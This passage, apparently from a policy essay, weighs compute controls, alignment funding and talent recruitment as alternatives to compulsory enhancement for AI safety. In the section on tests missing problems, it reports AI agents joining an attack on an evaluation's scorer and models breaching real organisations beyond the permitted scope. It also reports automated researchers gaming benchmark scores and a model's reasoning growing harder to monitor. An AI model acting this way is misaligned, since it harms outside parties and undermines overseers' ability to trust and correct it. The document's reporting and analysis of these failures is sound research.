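The European Union requires developers to report very large models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties that follow, including testing the model against deliberate attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The rules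 began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later.

The threshold is already out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. A reporting duty doesn't stop anyone from training a model, and its main value is in helping regulators learn which companies to examine, which they need to know for every stricter measure.

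US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* reports that the government bans sales of Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell, but has let certain Chinese customers buy the powerful H200 since late 2025. President Trump said that 25% would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill Roll Call describes would require a licence to export chips above a certain level of power and ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed it.

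Export controls slow Chinese developers, but the leading developers are American. The controls might reduce the danger indirectly by lengthening the American lead and giving American companies more time to be careful, but they might also push China to make its own chips sooner. A state defending an enhancement programme could fairly argue that export controls alone are not a real and substantial alternative.

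### Location checks, inspections and caps

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify that chips have stayed where the buyer said they would go. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to do this: inspecting the site, having companies attest to the location, or "pinging" the chip. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

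The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

Even if Congress passes the bill, the checks might be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee approved in March would accept "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the text she quotes supports both points.

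Inspectors could go further and check what chips are doing. Governments already inspect other dangerous industries. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But no government appears to inspect data centres for forbidden training. Many proposals would rely partly on automatic methods, such as meters built into chips or cryptographic proof of what a company trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these methods do not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on.

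The strictest tool is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a cap, but no country has adopted one.

### A draft treaty enforced through chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benson-Tilsen's former employer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty measures computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Its main terms are as follows.

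| What the treaty covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days |
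| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval |
| A suspected secret site | Inspectors get access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |

The limits on training and on clusters work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A person with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

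The treaty's cap on training compute is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. The European Union only starts to require reports at ten times the cap. People could still use models that already exist, and the treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The halt would last until researchers had solved alignment, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

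A serious weakness of the inspection terms is that the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a dangerous AI, could each block inspections of their own territory. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, and these two countries are its first members. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own satellites and intelligence services, and refusing an inspection would itself arouse suspicion.

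### How quickly a fixed cap wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits what once took

C × g^t.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that g has been about 3. After five years at that rate, a fixed cap permits what once took 3^5 = 243 times as much computing power. Higher estimates are less settled. They include about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty, and 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up", which is how much less computing power later developers need to match an existing model.

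Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to produce a dangerous AI. The last column of the table is based on an assumed requirement of 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times the treaty's cap.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed (g) | What a fixed cap permits after five years, relative to today | Time until a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 4.2 years |
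| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | about 1 million times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | about 780 million times | 1.1 years |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the problem. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on a better model's answers. If nobody was training better models, they would run out of ones to copy. But progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

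A government could lower the cap each year to keep pace, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller machines. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one H100 within five years. Many gaming computers already exceed that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumers' computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They propose banning research that makes training cheaper. They call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap cannot last without one. Benson-Tilsen thinks regulators have little chance of detecting this theoretical research.

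### Chips that nobody can find

A cap also fails if enough chips are outside the system. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the U.S. Senate that people had smuggled computers containing his company's chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said the chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes criminal charges against three people over chips worth billions of dollars.

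Reports cited in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* identify at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the price MIRI gives, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, and together those chips could reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than four days.

Today's export controls do little to follow chips after the sale, so current smuggling is not a fair test of a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, since so few factories can make them. Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s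 or more, which is 625 times the treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

Developers might also spread training over many small sites. The treaty would count chips as one cluster if they were networked to work together, and would ban research into training methods that could escape monitoring in this way. Both rules would be harder to enforce than a limit on large buildings.

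These weaknesses matter less if the controls do not have to last long. Suppose that compute controls halve the hazard rate from 5% to 2.5% a year (the halving is an invented figure). In the earlier timing model, they would have to last about 20 years to match an enhancement programme that brought the solution forward by ten years. A cap could hardly last that long without a successful ban on research. But the controls would have to last only about two years to match a one-year gain from compulsion. Even a cap that stopped working after four years could do that, if governments agreed to one.

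### Who bears the burden

The table uses Alexy's scale again, and the ratings are rough judgements.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Who would bear most of the burden | Interference with rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | In force in the EU | A few large developers | Minor |
| Export controls | In force in the United States | Chip companies and foreign buyers | Minor to moderate |
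| Location checks | Bill in Congress | Owners of exported data-centre chips | Minor |
| Inspecting data centres | Proposal | Data-centre owners and their customers | Moderate |
| Capping training runs | Proposal | Developers and some scientists | Moderate |
| Banning research | Proposal | AI researchers | Serious |
| Monitoring how people use AI | Companies do some already, but a state system is only a proposal | Potentially everyone who uses AI | Serious |

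Reporting requirements mainly affect commercial secrecy. A large company has to tell a regulator about its model, but the regulator can keep the details confidential. A location check shows where a chip is but not what its owner is doing with it. Export controls interfere more because they stop foreign companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong from buying chips, though few constitutions give anyone a right to buy another country's chips.

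Inspection raises a stronger privacy concern. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer wanting to train a medium-sized model would have to show officials all its code and training data, which could include health records, bank details and trade secrets. The treaty would require a log of each official's access and forbid inspectors from taking data away. Those safeguards would reduce the harm, but a leak could still expose private information about people who had never heard of the treaty.

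The burden on property is easier to remedy. Owners of large data centres would keep their buildings and chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware to a monitored site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the U.S. government seized chips for public use, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

A ban on research would burden people much more. MIRI's treaty would forbid researchers to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

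How many people such a ban would affect depends on how widely governments draw it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A law requiring every couple to conceive through IVF would affect far more people than either group.

Both inspections and research bans would give governments more power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse verification methods. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they argue that an unregulated race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They may be right, but a court applying the necessity test would also compare their treaty with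 milder controls.

Under the heading "Wouldn't a less costly plan work?", they argue that a cap without a research ban would lose its effect over time, that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that voluntary declarations would leave each country suspecting the other of hiding chips. If they are right that only the full treaty would prevent a catastrophe, opponents of compulsory enhancement who claim their alternative would be that safe must also accept the burden of the research ban. Opponents who need only match the benefit of compulsion can propose something weaker than the full treaty. Sastry and colleagues suggest limits that would suit such a proposal, including exempting small-scale computing, designing the checks to protect privacy, and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology.

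Monitoring users would affect far more people than any rule for developers. MIRI's 2025 treaty concentrates on training because its authors thought existing models could not yet do much to create a superintelligence. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up AI research, a treaty negotiated now might have to require checks on what people ask existing models to do, which could mean examining the private requests of millions of users. Governments have a better chance of avoiding that if they adopt controls on training before models that can substantially automate AI research become common.

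## Funding alignment research

A government can pay researchers to make AI safer, which restricts hardly anyone because nobody has to accept a grant or a salary. Taxpayers would have to contribute, but they would also pay for a compulsory enhancement programme, and courts rarely regard ordinary taxation as a serious interference with rights. More funding for alignment research therefore burdens rights less than any pause or compute control, since those restrict the people who build AI. Whether it is a good enough alternative to compulsory enhancement depends almost entirely on how well it would work.

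### What funders spend

The largest funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. This covers technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", such as training programmes, so only part of the money goes to alignment research itself.

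*AI safety funder bulletin* lists the other large funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion | Its own figures for safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly grants it recommends to donors; the 2026 figure doubles the first half-year |
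| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate, for a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly work on existential risk from AI |

Including six smaller funders, the total is about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Adding research institutes' budgets would count more of it twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. The total excludes government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

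Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which supply AI companies with computing power, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 400 times the safety funders' total, compared with about 800 times in 2025. The ratio is a poor measure of whether safety research is keeping up, since some of the money goes to data centres that run ordinary cloud services, and alignment theorists don't need data centres. But it suggests that a rich government could multiply safety funding many times over while spending far less than the industry does.

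### What extra money buys

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The money pays for researchers, AI models used as research assistants, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution pays well above academic salaries but won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It wants 40 to 80 employees within two years.

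Money also pays for independent evaluation. Coefficient Giving reports that Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Governments have started with smaller sums. The UK's Alignment Project has announced its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total, according to UK AISI. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of that total and says grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing time.

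Access to the newest models is harder to buy. Resolution predicts that AI companies will refuse access to outside researchers who lack strong security, and that they will sometimes be unable to grant it because others share in the decision. A donor can pay for the security but cannot make a company share its model. A government could require access by law, though this would make the company's trade secrets somewhat less secure.

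Funders disagree about whether the field is short of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new grantmaker would give away at least $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter named Scott doubted this because he could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well. The post's author replied that some groups want to diversify their donors and others are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

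If the reply is right, a government could fund more research fairly quickly by hiring people to assess it. But Resolution identifies a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams. Money relieves that shortage more slowly, and Resolution admits that its own recruiting may make it worse.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

AI systems might do some of the alignment work for which there are too few experienced people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open-weight models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), inventing facts, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

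Five AI agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent searched the literature, wrote a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closed was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

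The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by training a model for one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that copied a stronger model, used benchmark data, or clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

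Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method for each of the ten failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Each of these methods also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. These figures overstate the difference, because Anthropic also says the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

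The contest was also uneven because the human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Since the scores were noisy, that result was partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply more promising methods than people can, and that people can then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

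Another trial is closer to what safety from superintelligence would require, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a way to close 65% of the gap in an early version of Opus 4.8. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The 65% result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were almost equally capable, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index, and the same audit both guided the search and measured its success.

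The experiment shows that funders can already pay for useful alignment work by AI agents, but it does not establish that the methods would work in systems far more capable than today's. The agents could improve only what a benchmark measured, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through heavy training on other tasks.

### When the tests miss the problem

The 2026 incidents involved failures that companies had not measured well enough. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations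 during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope, to test whether a model breaks the rules. Researchers can now train against this failure, but they learned of it after the models had attacked outsiders, and learning this way works only while the failures are survivable.

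The incidents are mixed evidence about funding. They happened at two of the richest developers, so money alone did not prevent them. But Anthropic found that biased reasoning decreased across its released models over time, and it suspects better training is the reason. An opponent of enhancement could fairly say the incidents show how much useful work remains unfunded, especially work by people outside the companies.

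Automated researchers may also misbehave. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. If that continues, monitoring written reasoning may miss more cheating.

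Automated research could also go wrong without any cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The benchmarks made the experiment above fairly crisp. But someone must eventually judge whether all the evidence shows that a new model is safe, and people are bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. If researchers wrongly declared a superintelligence safe, they might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

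Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers overlook. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all rest on one mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%, and adding more tests that rest on the same assumption would not reduce it.

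Irving co-wrote this paper and heads Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation. Resolution hopes to catch more errors by checking experiments against mathematical theory, but it is "not confident that automation will work in time". A court should give weight to that doubt because it comes from people with a strong interest in the plan's success.

### Can money buy insight?

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment lacks ideas more than money, so he would regard much of this spending as irrelevant. He compares the task to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon, perhaps within 15 years, and suspects that aligning a superhuman mind is harder. On this view, a government could fund many more grants and get more experiments, papers and partial fixes, but not the insight the problem requires.

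His analogy supports enhancement less strongly than he needs it to. The engineers behind the Moon landing did not have to be far more intelligent than Archimedes, because they had inherited centuries of mathematics, physics and industry. If alignment resembles a Moon landing, researchers may need more time and a larger body of knowledge, which a long pause and steady funding could provide.

The best reply to Benson-Tilsen is that funding can start now, while strongly enhanced researchers could hardly begin work before about 2051. Funding can also attract people of proven ability. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reports that he took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI and will be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Twelve days after the first conversation,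 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him establish an institute. A grant cannot guarantee that he will solve anything, but it can, within weeks, change what a very able person works on.

AI systems may also provide insight. In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made a crucial finding in geometry. According to Hemmadi, Tsimerman had tried to solve the problem himself and called the result "a really impressive piece of work". Resolution treats recent progress in mathematics as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible. It adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models still have much worse judgement about this than the best human researchers.

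Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important AI research, because writing code was never the bottleneck. If he is right and AGI itself requires new insight, enhancement has more time to work. If AI does greatly speed up that research, it may also provide the insight that alignment needs, provided people can check its work. Neither proposal would help if companies reached AGI by scaling up current methods while alignment still needed insight that no machine or living person could supply.

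Nobody has shown that alignment is beyond present human ability. The lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that it is, since the funders above spent only about $500 million as recently as 2025 and few people have worked on the problem. Resolution's founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, but the state would have to show more than that the problem is hard. If no one alive can solve alignment, people with 50 more IQ points might not be able to either, and no one has any data on what such people could do.

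### How large an effect would be enough

The earlier timing model shows how far alignment research would have to lower p, the chance that AGI is fatal when it arrives, from its starting value of 100%. Write S40 and S50 for the chance that AGI has still not arrived by year 40 or year 50. An enhancement programme that brings the complete solution forward from year 50 to year 40 adds S40 − S50 to the chance of survival. Lowering p by d adds d × (1 − S50). The two are equal when

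d = (S40 − S50) / (1 − S50).

The last column makes the same calculation for compulsion alone, which in the earlier example moved the solution from year 41 to year 40.

| Hazard rate a year | Cut in p that matches the whole enhancement programme | Cut in p that matches compulsion alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (median expert) | 12.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5% (illustration) | 5.6 points | 0.7 points |
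| 11% (Metaculus date) | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |

If AGI is likely to come sooner, research has to achieve less to match enhancement, because fewer enhanced people would grow up in time to help. But researchers would also have less time. At an annual hazard rate of 11%, AGI has an even chance of arriving within six years.

Research can support the case against compulsion without completely solving alignment. At a hazard rate of 5%, opponents only need reasons to think that extra funding would make a fatal outcome about 0.7 percentage points less likely. A reduction of that size seems plausible, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research lowers p. If the money only improves models' behaviour on known failures, p might hardly change.

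Alignment research could also bring AGI closer by making AI systems more useful. Training models on human feedback, which Irving helped to establish as an alignment method, also made chatbots easier to sell. In the timing model, raising the yearly hazard from 5% to 5.1% would lower the chance of survival by about 0.5 points, most of the 0.6 points that research would need to gain. Funders can reduce this risk by choosing projects carefully and, as Resolution plans to do, reviewing results for dangerous uses before publishing them.

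A government that could pay for compulsory embryo selection could hardly argue that it cannot afford to fund every promising alignment project first. At Nucleus's price, scoring embryos for the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States each year would cost about $22 billion, not including IVF. That is about 12 times what the funders above expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, and more than researchers could put to good use at once.

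## Recruiting existing talent and enhancing consenting adults

Money for alignment research achieves little without people to do the work. A state can recruit people who are already alive, or it can try to make consenting adults more capable. Both measures have the same immediate aim as a reproductive enhancement programme, which is to have more capable people working on AI risk. They therefore count as alternatives even for Allen and Selgelid, who would compare only measures with the same specific goal. Recruitment also burdens hardly anyone's rights, because people can turn down a job offer or a scholarship.

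### How many able people there already are

Test-makers scale IQ scores to fit a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the same distribution described all 8.2 billion people now alive, it would give these expected numbers:

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | How rare | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
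| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

The estimates get rougher further down the table. Test-makers often set their scale by testing about 2,000 people, of whom perhaps three would be three standard deviations above the mean and probably none would be four above. Many adult tests go no higher than 160. Nobody knows whether the real distribution has fatter or thinner tails than the normal curve. Poor schooling and nutrition also lower scores in many countries, so it is inaccurate to assume a single worldwide mean of 100. Only a little over half of the people in each row are between 20 and 64. The figure of 260,000 could easily be several times too high or too low.

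The AI safety field is tiny by comparison. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate comes from a list of organisations and a guess at how many people at each one work on safety. Commenters thought it was too low because it leaves out many academics and Chinese institutes. But other errors inflate it. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, and a commenter from a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

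A columnist's rough estimate of the number of people working on safety at the AI companies is also small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Recruiting 1% of the 260,000 people in the four-deviation row would add 2,600 people and more than triple the field. Even if the field is five times as large as estimated, it equals only about 2% of that row.

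Current embryo selection would add few people to this pool. If it raised every American child's IQ by 3 points, about 4,000 more people with IQs above 145 would be born each year. By the same arithmetic, about 460,000 Americans are already above 145, and most of them are old enough to work.

### Pay, mentors and eight-stage interviews

Low pay no longer explains why so few of these people work on AI safety, at least at the best-funded organisations. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertises a salary of $250,000 to $450,000, while an older METR advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000. AI companies can still pay more, and people in academic posts or small charities earn much less, but a government could close most of that gap.

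Training places are scarce. MATS, the largest research fellowship for people entering the field, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18.

The selection method also favours people who already have relevant experience. For applicants to experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 for those whose experience was distant from the work. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would therefore score 80 out of 100. This makes sense if fellows must be useful within weeks, but it is a poor way to find a brilliant geometer who has never trained a neural network. However, MATS has a separate track for theory.

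More training places would require more mentors. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise newcomers. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, and they rely on references from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would be too damaging. At MATS's current ratio of mentors to trainees, 2,600 recruits arriving at once would need more than 2,000 mentors, about twice as many people as the whole field employed in 2025.

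The shortage would be easier to manage over several years, as recruits became mentors. If the whole field grew at 21% a year, the rate that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives for technical staff, it would take between six and seven years to add 2,600 people. Some of the supervision also doesn't require a leading scientist. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says that project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers, and that these posts are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety would rather do the research themselves.

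Experienced people from other professions have trouble entering AI safety for less defensible reasons. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run or recruit for its organisations. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet posts stay empty for months. A senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Others found it hard to attend work tests lasting several days because of travel and visas. Some recruiters asked questions that tested applicants' knowledge of the AI safety community rather than their ability to do the job.

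People who have struggled to get in are more likely to agree to such an interview. Employers also had complaints. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, but another regularly saw at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready to advance. A state could fix much of this cheaply by paying for professional recruiters and issuing visas quickly. It controls visas entirely, so it could hardly cite them as a reason why recruitment was unavailable.

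Many able people also don't believe that AI threatens humanity, or believe it but prefer their current work. Recruiters can only partly change this. But people can find a problem interesting without sharing the employer's fears, and some of the best candidates already share them. The AI company employees who signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, have relevant skills and are worried about AI.

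Enhanced people would face most of these obstacles too. They would need salaries, visas and someone to teach them what earlier researchers had tried, and they would have to decide that AI risk was worth working on. A state that cannot get 1% of today's most able people into the field has little reason to expect to do much better with the next generation. Strongly enhanced people might need less teaching, but they would have at least as many other career options.

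### What happens to the people who are trained

MATS publishes the most detailed outcome data. It had trained 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 round, and says they have co-written more than 150 papers. Ryan Kidd, answering donors' questions for MATS, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams. One of those organisations is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo's chief executive says it almost certainly would not have existed without MATS.

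We can't tell from these figures how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. MATS chooses people who are already skilled and keen, and some of those it rejects find another way in. A fair test would take applicants just above and just below the cut-off and compare their careers a few years later.

MATS also asked its alumni how the programme had helped. Of the 123 who replied, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. If the answers are at all representative, much of the benefit comes from convincing employers that alumni are capable, and employers could get some of that benefit by assessing applicants better.

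Some recruits end up helping to build more capable AI. In a 2024 alumni survey, MATS listed three former fellows who said they were working on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Three is a small number, and one of the two at Anthropic described the job as "alignment and pretraining". But a programme that trained thousands of people would probably send some to the companies whose work creates the danger. A state could reduce this loss by funding enough safety jobs for the people it trains.

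### Whether alignment needs people who do not yet exist

Benson-Tilsen could accept all these numbers and still reject the comparison. He wants many people at seven standard deviations above the mean, but recruiters would probably find nobody at that level, and would find only about eight people at six. Recruitment won't work if solving alignment takes a mind of that kind, but if it takes a few thousand more people as able as today's Fields medallists, enhancement is a slow way to get them.

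Research on gifted children gives him some support. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people several years older. This separated children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age. Researchers followed them for decades. Even within the top 1%, children with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents and published more research. In one group of 320 with scores that about one child in 10,000 reaches, 44% held doctorates by their late thirties. So higher ability remains an advantage beyond the modest threshold where people sometimes claim it stops mattering.

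One in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The study followed almost nobody at five standard deviations, let alone seven, so we can't tell from it whether the trend continues, steepens or fades. It also measured achievements, such as doctorates and patents, that are very different from the insight Benson-Tilsen wants. These usually show success in an established field, and alignment may need someone to found a new one. High scorers probably also got better teaching and more encouragement because of their scores.

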